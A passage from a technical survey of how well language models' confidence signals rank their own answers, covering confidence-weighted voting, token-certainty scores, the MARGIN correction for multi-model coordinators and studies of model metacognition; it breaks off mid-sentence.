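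The researchers wanted to improve on self-consistency, a method that samples several responses and returns the most common answer. Their version gives response *i*, with confidence *c*ᵢ, a vote of

$$v_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

and returns the answer with the largest total. A very large *T* makes all votes equal, which is plain self-consistency. As *T* approaches zero, only the most confident response counts. The researchers chose *T* for each model and confidence signal on a tenth of the questions.

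This choice matters because a weighted vote, unlike a ranking, depends on the scale of the confidence. With ratings from 0 to 100 and *T* = 1, a response rated ten points higher than another gets *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight. At that setting, votes weighted by stated confidence were 1.4% less accurate than plain votes of ten responses. With a tuned *T*, they were 0.4% more accurate, although the order of the ratings was the same.

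Taubenfeld and colleagues defined within-question discrimination to predict which signals would help. It is the same as pairwise resolution over all pairs of answers to the same question, except in how it treats ties.

The comparison covered four signals on the same responses. The saving is the share of a plain vote's responses that a weighted vote of ten makes unnecessary. With P(True), for example, a plain vote needed 18.6 responses on average to match a weighted vote of ten, so the saving is 1 − 10/18.6, or 46%.

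| Confidence signal | ECE | Brier score | Within-question discrimination | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% | 46% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 0.192 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Stated rating, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Stated rating, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% | 10% |

The binary rating has by far the best calibration and the worst ranking. Its ECE is probably low because Taubenfeld and colleagues computed ECE after temperature scaling. If a model rates most of its answers 1, scaling can move that value close to the model's overall accuracy, and a constant confidence equal to accuracy has an ECE of 0. A well-calibrated method can still be useful, since P(True) has the second-best ECE and the largest saving.

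Ranking the four signals by within-question discrimination gives the same order as ranking them by the share of responses they save. This is modest evidence of a relation, because a random order of four items would match one time in 24. The relation also fails across datasets. Averaged over the nine models, P(True) scored 64.2% on MATH and saved 34% of the responses, but it scored 57.4% on Big-Bench-Hard and saved 47%. The score is therefore more useful for comparing signals on the same responses than for predicting the saving on new questions, which also depends on how often the vote is close and how widely the wrong answers are spread.

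P(True) ranked responses better than chance in all 36 combinations of model and dataset, from 53.5% for Qwen2.5 72B on Big-Bench-Hard to 81.4% for the 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K. In the one combination the researchers examined in detail, Gemma 2 9B on MATH, the response with higher confidence was more often the correct one as the gap in confidence grew. Two human readers, who saw neither the confidence nor the correct answer, looked for flaws in 90 responses to MMLU-Pro questions. They found signs of poor reasoning, such as unfinished calculations, in 67% of the responses with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence.

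### How ties affect the published scores

Taubenfeld and colleagues describe 50% as the chance level. This is correct only if ties count as half or do not occur, but their printed formula gives ties no credit. They do not say how they counted ties.

The binary rating's results suggest that the 52.2% includes half credit for ties. With only two possible ratings, a correct response beats an incorrect one only if it is rated 1 and the other 0. If the 52.2% counted only such wins, the model would need to rate about 72% of correct responses 1 and about 72% of incorrect responses 0, assuming the rates were similar on every question. With half credit for ties, the rating would then score 72%, far above P(True), and it would be strange for it to save only 10% of the responses. If the 52.2% already includes half credit, the model rated correct responses 1 only about four percentage points more often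 than incorrect ones, which fits the small saving much better.

The rule should make little difference for P(True), which rarely gives two responses exactly the same value if it is computed to enough decimals. The rule could matter a great deal for the rating from 0 to 100, because models tend to reuse a few round numbers.

### Weaker results on newer reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, have mostly scored lower on this test. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on three mathematics competitions and a set of olympiad-level science questions. They sampled 64 or 128 responses per question and averaged the AUROC over questions. Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the AUROC for confidence stated on a scale from 0 to 100 averaged 0.53 and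 ranged from 0.44 to 0.61. The AUROC for P(True) averaged 0.57 and ranged from 0.44 to 0.72.

One of the five, Ministral3-14B, tended to be more confident in its incorrect answers by several measures. On all four benchmarks, its self-certainty, a score computed from token probabilities, had an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.41, and its P(True) had an AUROC below 0.5. The older Mistral models had some of the best P(True) scores in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues. Both the questions and the training changed between the two studies, so we cannot say which caused the difference, but a signal that ranks correct answers higher in one generation of models may not do so in the next.

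*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports similar values on factual questions, with ten responses to each. Among responses to the same question, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.596 for Qwen3-14B and 0.544 for Ministral-3-8B. On trivia questions, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.825 over all responses, but only 0.639 among responses to the same question.

### Token certainty within and across questions

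Zhou and colleagues measured both abilities on the same responses. Five reasoning models answered 60 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered each question 512 times.

The researchers computed four scores from the probabilities of possible next tokens and averaged each score over the response:

- Maximum log probability is the logarithm of the probability of the most likely token.
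- Negative entropy is higher when the probability is concentrated on few tokens.
- Self-certainty is the average negative log probability of the 20 most likely tokens, so it is high when the alternatives are very unlikely.
- The logit gap is the difference in log probability between the most likely token and the 20th.

The comparison across questions used every pair of questions that the model answered correctly at different rates. The result is the share of pairs in which the question with the higher rate also had the higher average certainty, with ties counted as half. Like AUROC, it is 0.5 at chance and 1 for a perfect order.

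| Model | Logit gap, within questions | Logit gap, across questions | Max. log probability, within questions | Max. log probability, across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 | 0.493 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 | 0.501 | 0.642 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.667 | 0.775 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.568 | 0.732 | 0.471 | 0.610 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.668 | 0.508 | 0.628 |

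For every model and every score, certainty ranked questions better than it ranked responses to the same question. The signal within questions also depended on the formula used for certainty. For the two Qwen models, the logit gap had a moderate signal, while maximum log probability had none. Self-certainty gave almost the same values as the logit gap, and negative entropy gave almost the same values as maximum log probability.

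Part of the advantage across questions comes from very easy and very hard questions. A question that the model always gets right is easy to distinguish from one that it never gets right, but neither has any within-question pairs. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with both correct and incorrect responses, the logit gap's average score across questions fell from 0.740 to 0.666, compared with 0.615 within questions. The interval around the remaining difference included zero. For maximum log probability, the difference remained clear (0.606 across questions against 0.528 within them).

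All four scores were near chance within questions for GPT-OSS-20B, at 0.508 to 0.529. That result applies to certainty averaged over the whole response. On the 2025 AIME questions, Iwase and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.592 for the same model's P(True) and 0.645 for certainty near the end of the response.

### Where in a response the information lies

The beginning of a response shows how hard the question is for the model, but almost nothing about whether this particular response will be correct. Zhou and colleagues averaged the logit gap over different parts of each response:

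| Part of the response | Within questions | Across questions |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 tokens | 0.500 | 0.723 |
| Last 1,000 tokens | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| Whole response | 0.615 | 0.740 |

The score for the first 1,000 tokens was exactly chance, which is unsurprising because a model has often not yet made the step that will lead one response to the right answer and another to a wrong one. The score rose toward the end of the response and was highest, at 0.651, for the last 5%. It was still 0.628 for the last 1,000 tokens after the tokens of the final answer were removed, so the signal does not come only from those tokens. For GPT-OSS-20B, using only the last 1,000 tokens raised the score from 0.529 to 0.584, but for Gemma 4-26B it lowered the score from 0.568 to 0.533.

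The researchers used this difference to build a method that samples responses to a question until 32 of them have high enough certainty in their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has sampled 256 in total. Hard questions therefore receive more responses. In the final vote, a response counts for more if its last 500 tokens rank higher in certainty. The method answered 79.54% of questions correctly, compared with 78.71% for a plain vote of 256 responses, and used 17.6% as many tokens.

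Most of that saving comes from sampling fewer responses. A plain vote of 32 responses uses 12.5% of the tokens and reaches 78.27% accuracy. Using early certainty to decide how many responses to sample, again with a plain vote, raised accuracy to 78.44% but used about 40% more tokens. Weighting the votes by late certainty then added 1.10 points without more sampling. The weaker of the two kinds of information therefore improved accuracy more here, because the method used it for the decision it was relevant to.

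### Weighting by pair or by question

Taubenfeld et al. count every within-question pair equally, while Zhou et al. and Iwase et al. compute a score for each question and average the scores. The choice matters more with more responses per question. With 512 responses, a question answered correctly half the time gives 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs, and a question with a single error gives 511. The first question therefore counts about 128 times as much as the second when pairs count equally. With the 30 responses that Taubenfeld et al. used, the ratio is 225 to 29, or about 8.

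One average can be above chance while the other is below it. Suppose confidence scores 80% on one evenly split question and 40% on each of 100 questions with a single error. With 512 responses to each question, the average is 62% by pair and 40% by question. Weighting by pair hides poor ranking on the many questions where errors are rare. It can also hide poor ranking where correct answers are rare, even though a good ranking on those questions could identify a correct answer that a plain vote would miss.

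Question weighting, by contrast, can hide poor ranking on evenly split questions, where the choice between responses is hardest to settle by counting. It also gives full weight to very noisy scores. When a question has only one incorrect response, its score is just the share of correct responses ranked above that one.

Zhou and colleagues report averages both by question and by pair. For the logit gap, the average over models was 0.615 by question and 0.583 by pair. For Gemma 4-26B, it was 0.568 by question but 0.498 by pair, so whether this model ranks its own responses better than chance depends on the weighting. The lower values by pair mean that certainty tended to rank responses worse on questions more evenly split between correct and incorrect responses. Reporting both averages, or a separate score for each range of accuracy, would show this.

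Neither within-question average is close to the pooled AUROC, which was 0.799 for the logit gap. Over 99% of the mixed pairs in this study consist of responses to different questions.

### From a good ranking to a correct vote

A confidence-weighted vote can choose a wrong answer even when confidence ranks the responses perfectly. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one correct response with confidence 2 loses to four identical wrong responses with confidence 1 each. If one of the wrong responses had confidence 2 and the correct response had confidence 1, the ranking would be poor and the wrong answer would win by 5 to 1. The wrong answer wins in both cases, so the accuracy of a weighted vote does not measure how well confidence ranks responses.

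The vote depends on the size of the weights and on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a share *p* of the responses is correct and all others give the same wrong answer. With many samples, the correct answer wins if

$$p\,\bar{w}_{\text{correct}} > (1-p)\,\bar{w}_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two averages are the mean weights of correct and wrong responses. At *p* = 0.2, correct responses need more than four times the weight of wrong ones, and in the example they have only twice the weight. If the four wrong responses had given four different answers, the correct one would have won by 2 to 1.

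Iwase and colleagues obtained a larger ratio by testing whether an answer reappears. They cut off each response after 75% of its tokens, had the model generate the rest again, and gave more weight to answers that reappeared. With GPT-OSS-120B on the science questions, 66% of correct answers and 22% of wrong ones reappeared, a ratio of about three. If every question had only one wrong answer and these same rates, the correct answer would win the weighted vote whenever it made up more than about 25% of the responses, whereas a plain vote requires more than 50%.

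Reasoning can make wrong answers harder to outvote. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, with reasoning on and off, and measured how often two randomly chosen wrong responses to the same question gave the same answer. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons, for example from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems. It also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the responses were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled. On the mathematics problems, a vote among eight responses corrected about a quarter of the errors that a single response would make, with or without reasoning.

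Althoubi also tried seven kinds of confidence-weighted vote on eight models and the same five benchmarks, with eight responses per problem. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. But the weighted and plain votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of cases, so weighting could have raised accuracy by at most 1.5 points, and benchmarks of 83 to 500 problems are too small to detect a gain of that size reliably. Taubenfeld and colleagues used far more questions and found gains with every signal, though their best signal improved accuracy by only 1.1% with ten responses. Together, the two studies suggest that weighting usually helps a little.

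Choosing the single most confident response, in contrast, usually does worse than a plain vote. When Taubenfeld and colleagues used P(True) to pick one of ten responses, it was only as accurate as a plain vote over 5.4 responses. Zhou and colleagues report an accuracy of 73.85% for the response with the highest self-certainty out of 256, 78.71% for a plain vote, and 79.63% for a vote weighted by the rank of self-certainty. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a version of Qwen3-14B trained to state calibrated confidence answered trivia questions 16 times each. The most confident response was right on 77.75% of questions, a plain vote on 78.59%, and a weighted vote on 79.05%. At least one of the 16 responses was right on 87.19% of questions, so a better way of choosing could gain up to about eight points over the weighted vote.

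Picking the most confident response can be less accurate than a plain vote, even when confidence ranks responses better than chance. Suppose confidence is normally distributed, as in the earlier section on scores near chance, and the within-question score is 62%, about the average for P(True). If seven of ten responses are correct, the vote is always right, but the most confident response is right only 83% of the time. If only three are correct and the other seven share a wrong answer, the vote is always wrong, and the most confident response is right 47% of the time. On a mix of these questions, picking the most confident response beats the vote only if more than about 26% are of the second kind.

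## Different models answering the same question

When several models answer the same question, a coordinator (the program or person collecting the answers) has to decide which answer to use. Choosing the most confident model's answer works only if confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones across different models. Scores computed for one model at a time cannot measure this.

### Armstrong's experiment

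Armstrong tested this on programming problems with 18 models, all since superseded. The models ranged from 7 billion to several hundred billion parameters, and nine ran on cloud services and nine on local machines. The problems came from three benchmarks. HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (399) contain short Python exercises, and BigCodeBench (148) has harder tasks. Each model wrote a program and stated a confidence from 0 to 100, and the program counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests.

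Armstrong recorded the answers and replayed them to a simulated coordinator, with the problems in 100 different random orders. Every method therefore worked from the same answers. For each problem, the coordinator scored all the answers and made its choice before learning which were correct.

Armstrong pools the mixed pairs from all problems, so the problems that divide the models most evenly count most. A problem that half the models solve provides 81 pairs, and a problem that only one model fails provides 17.

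With confidence as the models stated it, pairwise resolution was 46.53% on HumanEval, 49.94% on MBPP and 42.37% on BigCodeBench. The interval for BigCodeBench runs from 38.99% to 45.58%, entirely below 50%, so the more confident model was wrong more often than right on that benchmark. If any pairs tied in confidence, the more confident model was right in less than 42.37% of the remaining pairs.

The result depends on which models are in the pool. For the nine cloud models alone, the score was 45.73%, with an interval from 40.07% to 51.43%. Because the interval includes 50%, this does not establish inversion. The test was also weaker, since these nine models form only 36 of the 153 model pairs. An earlier version of the study, from May 2026, reported 59.1% on HumanEval with 19 models.

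### Overconfident weak models are not the same as inverted pairs

Armstrong also found that the models with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate (r = −0.692). This helps explain the inversion but is a separate finding, because the correlation uses one average confidence and one accuracy per model, whereas pairwise resolution compares confidences on each problem.

A less accurate model can be more confident on average even when pairwise resolution is perfect. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time, with confidence 0.90 when right and 0.50 when wrong. Model B is right 40% of the time, with confidence 0.85 when right and 0.80 when wrong. Average confidence is 0.74 for A and 0.82 for B. Pairwise resolution is still 100%, because the correct answer has the higher confidence both when only A is right (0.90 to 0.80) and when only B is right (0.85 to 0.50).

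When each model's confidence changes little from one problem to the next, a negative correlation leads to inversion, because the weaker model in a pair tends to be more confident on every problem.

### The correction, step by step

Armstrong's method, MARGIN, learns from each model's results how far to trust its stated confidence. It divides the confidence scale into three equal bands, with boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3, and keeps two running averages for each model in each band. One is the model's accuracy, *a*, and the other is its stated confidence, *s*. Both start at the middle of the band. After each answer in the band, with confidence *c* and result *o* (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), they become

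$$a \leftarrow 0.96\,a + 0.04\,o, \qquad s \leftarrow 0.96\,s + 0.04\,c$$

Older results therefore gradually lose weight, so the averages adjust when task difficulty changes. The ratio *a*/*s* is the correction factor for the band. A model that is right 60% of the time when it states 0.90 ends up with a factor of about 0.67.

A band with few answers gives an unreliable factor. MARGIN therefore blends it with a factor for the model as a whole, a technique called shrinkage. After *n* answers in the band, the factor is

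$$g = \frac{n}{n+100}\,g_{\text{band}} + \frac{100}{n+100}\,g_{\text{model}}$$

The corrected confidence is *g* × *c*, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Finally, the coordinator takes a vote weighted by the corrected confidences.

Suppose a model always states 0.95 but solves only 40% of the problems. Both averages for the top band start at 0.833. After 50 problems, the starting value has a weight of 0.96⁵⁰, or 13%, so on average *a* has fallen to 0.46 and *s* has risen to 0.93. The factor is then 0.49, so the model's 0.95 counts as 0.46. Shrinkage has no effect here, because all the answers are in one band and the two factors are equal.

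### Scores after the correction

The correction raised pairwise resolution on all three benchmarks. The table also gives the share of problems where the coordinator chose a correct program and the share where two or more answers tied for the largest total.

| | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise resolution, stated confidence | 46.5% | 49.9% | 42.4% |
| Pairwise resolution, corrected | 81.7% | 81.3% | 63.4% |
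| Problems with a tie for first place, stated | 62.2% | 59.9% | 78.5% |
| Problems with a tie for first place, corrected | 16.1% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Correct choices, stated | 86.2% | 81.6% | 15.1% |
| Correct choices, corrected | 95.0% | 92.2% | 27.9% |

With stated confidence, most problems in the last two rows ended in a tie for the top answer, probably because many models state the same round number and write different programs. The figures in the table are calculated as if the coordinator picks at random among tied answers. On that assumption, the gain is clear on every benchmark, including HumanEval, where it is 8.8 points (interval 6.6 to 11.1).

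Armstrong's main analysis instead breaks ties by a fixed order of model names, and under that rule the HumanEval result is inconclusive. That order is unrelated to confidence but can put a strong model first by chance, so breaking ties at random is the fairer test of what confidence contributes.

The correction also lowered ECE in a separate test, in which the nine cloud models worked through HumanEval and then BigCodeBench. On BigCodeBench, ECE was 66.8 percentage points for their stated confidence and 13.0 for the corrected confidence. A standard alternative, which updates a logistic curve for each model after every answer, reached 15.3. This result supports using the correction to repair the confidence scale, but it does not show that the correction helps in choosing among the models' answers.

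### Why rescaling works here

An increasing rescaling cannot change the score of a single model, but it can change the score of a pool if each model has its own rescaling. In the example from the first section, model A has confidence 0.95 when right and 0.90 when wrong, and model B has 0.70 and 0.60. Suppose B is the one that is right in 80% of their disagreements. A is always more confident, so pairwise resolution is 20%. Now multiply A's confidence by a constant and leave B's alone:

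| Factor for A | A right / wrong | B right / wrong | Pairwise resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.60 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.665 / 0.63 | 0.70 / 0.60 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.70 / 0.60 | 80% |

Each model still ranks its own answers perfectly in every row. Only the order between the models changes.

The last two rows show two ways to improve. With a factor of 0.6, B always has the higher confidence, so the coordinator always follows B, the better model. With a factor of 0.7, the two models' confidence ranges overlap enough for the gap between A's confidence when right and when wrong to affect the choice, and the coordinator follows A on the problems that only A solves.

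MARGIN's factors depend on the band and change over time, so the correction is not one fixed increasing function and could reorder a model's own answers to different problems. However, each model answers each problem only once here, so every mixed pair contains answers from two different models.

### Knowing the model or knowing the answer

A score of 82% could come entirely from knowing which models are better. Suppose two models have accuracies *p* and *q*, with *p* the higher, and their errors are independent. A coordinator that always follows the better one, without looking at confidence, has a pairwise resolution of

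$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}$$

If two models' errors are independent and exactly one of them answers a question correctly, the more accurate model is the correct one 86% of the time for accuracies of 90% and 60%, 79% for 30% and 10%, and 57% for 25% and 20%. Armstrong's corrected scores are within the range that accuracy alone could produce in a pool of strong and weak models. Scoring the same pairs by each model's running accuracy and comparing the results would show what confidence adds.

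Some of Armstrong's other results suggest that most of the gain comes from knowing which model gave the answer. On BigCodeBench, using one band per model instead of three gave nearly the same ECE (13.05 against 13.10), so a single correction factor per model was enough, at least for calibration. In the May version, always using the best model solved 32.4% of the BigCodeBench problems, compared with 27.5% for the corrected vote and 14.9% for the uncorrected one. The coordinator would have to know in advance which model was best, but the comparison doesn't show that confidence added anything beyond that knowledge.

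Armstrong also tried replacing each model's stated confidence with its accuracy on its last 200 answers. When the nine cloud models started on BigCodeBench, this gave an ECE 7.4 points lower than MARGIN's. When they started on HumanEval and then moved to BigCodeBench, it gave an ECE 30.5 points higher. BigCodeBench has only 148 problems, so the last 200 answers always included some from HumanEval, which is easier. MARGIN's advantage in that test may therefore come from phasing out old results faster rather than from using confidence.

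### How much of the signal belongs to each model

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) studied more directly whether a model's confidence reflects its own abilities or only how hard the question looks to any model. In early 2026 they tested 20 models, all now superseded, on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before answering each question, the models gave a yes-or-no prediction of whether they could answer it correctly.

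For two models A and B, they computed two differences on each question: A's correctness minus B's, and A's confidence minus B's. Each difference is 1, 0 or −1. They then measured whether the two differences rise and fall together across questions, using Kendall's tau-b. This statistic takes every pair of questions and checks whether the one with the larger difference in correctness also has the larger difference in confidence:

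$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_1)(N-T_2)}}$$

*C* is the number of question pairs that agree in direction, and *D* is the number that disagree. *N* is the total number of question pairs. *T*₁ is the number of pairs tied on correctness, and *T*₂ is the number tied on confidence. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

Unlike pairwise resolution, tau-b gives no credit for knowing only which model is better overall. If a coordinator gives model A a confidence of 0.8 and model B 0.4 on every question, pairwise resolution may be high, but tau-b cannot be computed because the difference in confidence never changes.

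The average tau-b over pairs of models was small: 0.037 on general-knowledge questions from SQuAD, 0.025 on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH, and 0.072 on the competition problems of MATH. Moran and Whiting compared these values with two null distributions, each showing the values tau-b would take if the data lacked a particular kind of structure.

For the first null, they shuffled each model's correctness and each model's confidence across questions, all independently. This preserves each model's accuracy and share of yes answers but removes any link between confidence and correctness, so tau-b averages about zero. The real values were slightly but significantly higher.

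The second null keeps each model's confidence and correctness together but shuffles the questions separately for A and B. Each model's confidence still predicts its own correctness equally well, but the same questions are no longer hard for both models. Tau-b was much higher under this null than in the real data on every benchmark except MATH.

The covariance between the two differences, which behaves in a similar way, shows why. With *p* for correctness and *c* for confidence, it is

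$$\mathrm{Cov}(p_A,c_A)+\mathrm{Cov}(p_B,c_B)-\mathrm{Cov}(p_A,c_B)-\mathrm{Cov}(p_B,c_A)$$

The first two terms measure how well each model's confidence predicts its own correctness, and the last two measure how well it predicts the other model's. The first null removes all four terms, and the second removes only the last two. If the real total is near zero while the first two terms are not, A's confidence must predict B's correctness about as well as B's own confidence does.

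A value below the second null does not prove that all of the signal is shared. Suppose two models are each right half the time and each say yes half the time, and their correctness has a correlation of 0.6. Suppose also that each model's confidence depends only on its own correctness, with a correlation of 0.3. The correlation between the two differences is then 0.20, compared with 0.30 under the second null. But a drop almost to zero, as on SQuAD, is hard to explain unless most of the signal is shared.

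Even the small remaining signal may not reflect self-knowledge. Suppose both models correctly predict that their answers are right on easy questions and wrong on hard ones. On medium questions, the stronger model correctly predicts that its answer is right, and the weaker correctly predicts that its answer is wrong. Tau-b is 1, although each model has only estimated the difficulty and applied its own threshold. Moran and Whiting therefore compared pairs of models with similar accuracy, and the signal disappeared on every benchmark except MATH. This comparison uses fewer pairs, so it could miss a weak effect.

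On MATH, the signal came from pairs of one reasoning model and one other model, with a median tau-b of 0.129. The reasoning models often solved the problem when asked whether they could. Moran and Whiting do not count this as self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it. A coordinator can ignore this distinction because confidence that comes from solving the problem still helps it choose an answer.

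### What this means for believing the more confident model

If each model's confidence is a shared estimate of the question's difficulty plus that model's fixed tendency toward higher or lower confidence, the shared part cancels when we compare two models on the same question, and the remaining difference is the same on every question. Choosing the more confident model therefore always selects the same model, and correcting each model's scale can only change which model that is.

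Shared difficulty can still help users decide when to trust any of the answers. Moran and Whiting asked one or two models per benchmark for 20 yes-or-no judgments on each question, and compared the share of yes answers with the average judgment of all the models. The group average predicted the model's correctness better in six of seven cases. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the group average had an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.622 for the model's own judgments. But the group average is the same for every model, so it cannot help users choose between them.

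These findings may not carry over fully to Armstrong's setting, where models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 after writing a program. A model that has just worked on a problem may have more information about whether its answer is correct than one that has only read the question, and a yes-or-no judgment cannot record small differences in confidence.

There is some evidence that a model's activations hold information about its own correctness that another model's activations lack. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using internal activations recorded after it read the question but before it answered. Classifiers did about as well with another model's activations as with the model's own. However, the models were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions,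 so the researchers then tested only questions that exactly one of two models answered correctly.

On those questions, the model's own activations had a small advantage in factual recall. In a test with four models, their AUROC was 0.015 to 0.034 higher on two trivia benchmarks, averaged over the network's layers. They had no such advantage in mathematics. Even in factual recall, the reported gaps imply an AUROC of only about 0.49 to 0.57 for the model's own activations. So on the questions where a coordinator has to choose, little of this signal was available before the model answered.

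### Records of past performance

A record of a model's past results seems to help predict whether it will be correct more than self-assessment does. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from an MMLU question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were 77.6% accurate, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were 78.2% accurate. When the predictors also saw the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the correct answers. This suggests having one strong model rate all the candidates, which would also put the ratings on a single scale.

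*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) tested whether a model's confidence indicates when its forecast will be closer to the truth than an outside forecast. The stated confidence of four models did about as well as chance, with AUROCs from 0.463 to 0.501. Fitting each model's confidence to its past results raised these only slightly, to between 0.533 and 0.572. A score that combined several signals with the record of past comparisons reached 0.681.

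Routers, which pick a model before any model has answered, also depend mostly on general knowledge of the models. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 routing methods and concludes that they learn broad patterns of ability but often miss which model will be right on a particular question. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), the best single model answered 245 of 294 questions correctly, and assigning one fixed model to each type of task raised this to 262 at less than half the cost. Of the 29 questions that the best model reliably missed and another model reliably got right, this assignment corrected 21, leaving at most eight for a method that looks at the individual question.

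### The need for feedback on every answer

MARGIN requires feedback on whether every model's answer was correct, including the answers the coordinator did not choose. In practice, people often find out only whether the chosen answer worked. Armstrong simulated this by updating only the model with the highest corrected confidence. After the move from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, the ECE was 46.5 instead of 13.0. A model that the coordinator never selects keeps its old correction factor, even if that factor is no longer accurate.

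Full feedback is easy to get when tests exist for every program, but then the coordinator can often run the tests first and choose a program that passes. The method is more useful when results arrive after the choice and cover all the answers, as with forecasts of the same event. Armstrong's pairwise scores come only from programming problems, so they do not measure how well the correction would rank forecasts.

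The code and data are not public, so other researchers cannot yet rescore the pairs using accuracy alone or test how much the 42.4% on BigCodeBench depends on a few weak, overconfident models.

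## Different confidence signals compared on the same answers

A near-chance score can mean either that the model has no information about which of its answers are right or that the chosen signal doesn't reflect the information it has. To tell these apart, researchers compute several confidence signals for the same answers. Every signal is then scored on the same pairs of correct and incorrect answers, so a difference in score cannot come from different errors.

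*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compares different confidence signals on the same answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small and now superseded model. The model answered 1,000 trivia questions and got 57.2% right, which gives about 245,000 mixed pairs (one correct answer and one incorrect).

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| Entropy of the first token's probabilities | 0.701 |
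| Probe, last layer | 0.805 |
| Probe, best of six positions | 0.837 |

The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions, so most pairs were tied. Its token probabilities ranked the same answers much better, so the near-chance score is specific to stated confidence. The probes, which read the model's internal activations, did better still, but Cacioli had trained them on 2,000 other trivia questions with marked answers. The weakest of the six probes scored 0.619. Cacioli also cites earlier probes that scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance.

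The same study lists an AUROC of 0.999 for self-consistency over ten samples. That figure is not comparable with the others, because the confidence score is the number of samples that were correct, which requires the answer key. A user without the key could only count how many samples agree.

### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to stand by its answer. Four models that answer without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, took 2,000 factual questions with four options and 500 science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, either on a scale of ten verbal labels or as a number from 0 to 100. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or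 to say "I don't know". The model rated its confidence without being told that this choice would follow.

The log-probability signal, computed from the probabilities of the option letters, had an AUROC for correctness between 0.62 and 0.80. Stated numbers scored between 0.51 and 0.68, and verbal labels between 0.53 and 0.65.

Kumaran then computed a second AUROC for each signal, measuring how well the signal separates the answers the model later kept from those it withheld. This second AUROC exceeded the AUROC for correctness by more than 0.05 in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations for the verbal labels, but in only two for log-probability.

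Stated confidence could produce this gap even if it were only a weak estimate of correctness. If a model kept every answer it rated at 80 or more, the rating would predict the decision perfectly, however weakly it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore subtracted from each verbal rating the part that a straight-line fit could predict from log-probability. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49. The part of log-probability that the ratings could not predict had a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness.

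In these models, then, stated confidence adds almost nothing about correctness that log-probability lacks, but it does add something about commitment. (In some combinations, the remainder's score for correctness was below 0.5. This does not mean that the ratings were inverted, because the subtraction leaves some log-probability in the remainder with its sign reversed.)

Log-probability's advantage did not extend to reasoning models, where stated confidence ranked answers better in four of the seven combinations for which Kumaran could compute both signals. One likely reason is that a reasoning model has mostly settled on an answer before it writes the option letter, so the probability of that letter is near 1 and reflects little of the earlier uncertainty. Stated confidence was still linked to commitment in these models. It predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15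 of 16 combinations, by a median of 0.16.

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after it answered a factual question. A probe predicting the model's later decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, even though the model had not yet been asked to decide. A probe predicting correctness reached only 0.66, about the same as a combination of the model's log-probability and its two stated ratings. So probes do not always reveal more about correctness than the model's outputs do.

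### Equal calibration, unequal resolution

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares three confidence signals in five older Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions from each of three factual and three mathematics sets. The verbal signal was one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". The behavioral signal was agreement among ten sampled answers. The internal signal came from a probe that read the model's activations at the end of the question, before any answer.

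The pooled ECEs were almost equal, at 0.0356 for the verbal signal, 0.0427 for the behavioral and 0.0368 for the internal. These figures cover different questions, however, because many combinations of model and question set lacked a usable value for one signal or another. In a follow-up analysis of the same answers, the verbal signal covered 1,166 test questions, the behavioral 2,451 and the internal 2,400. Only 842 questions had all three:

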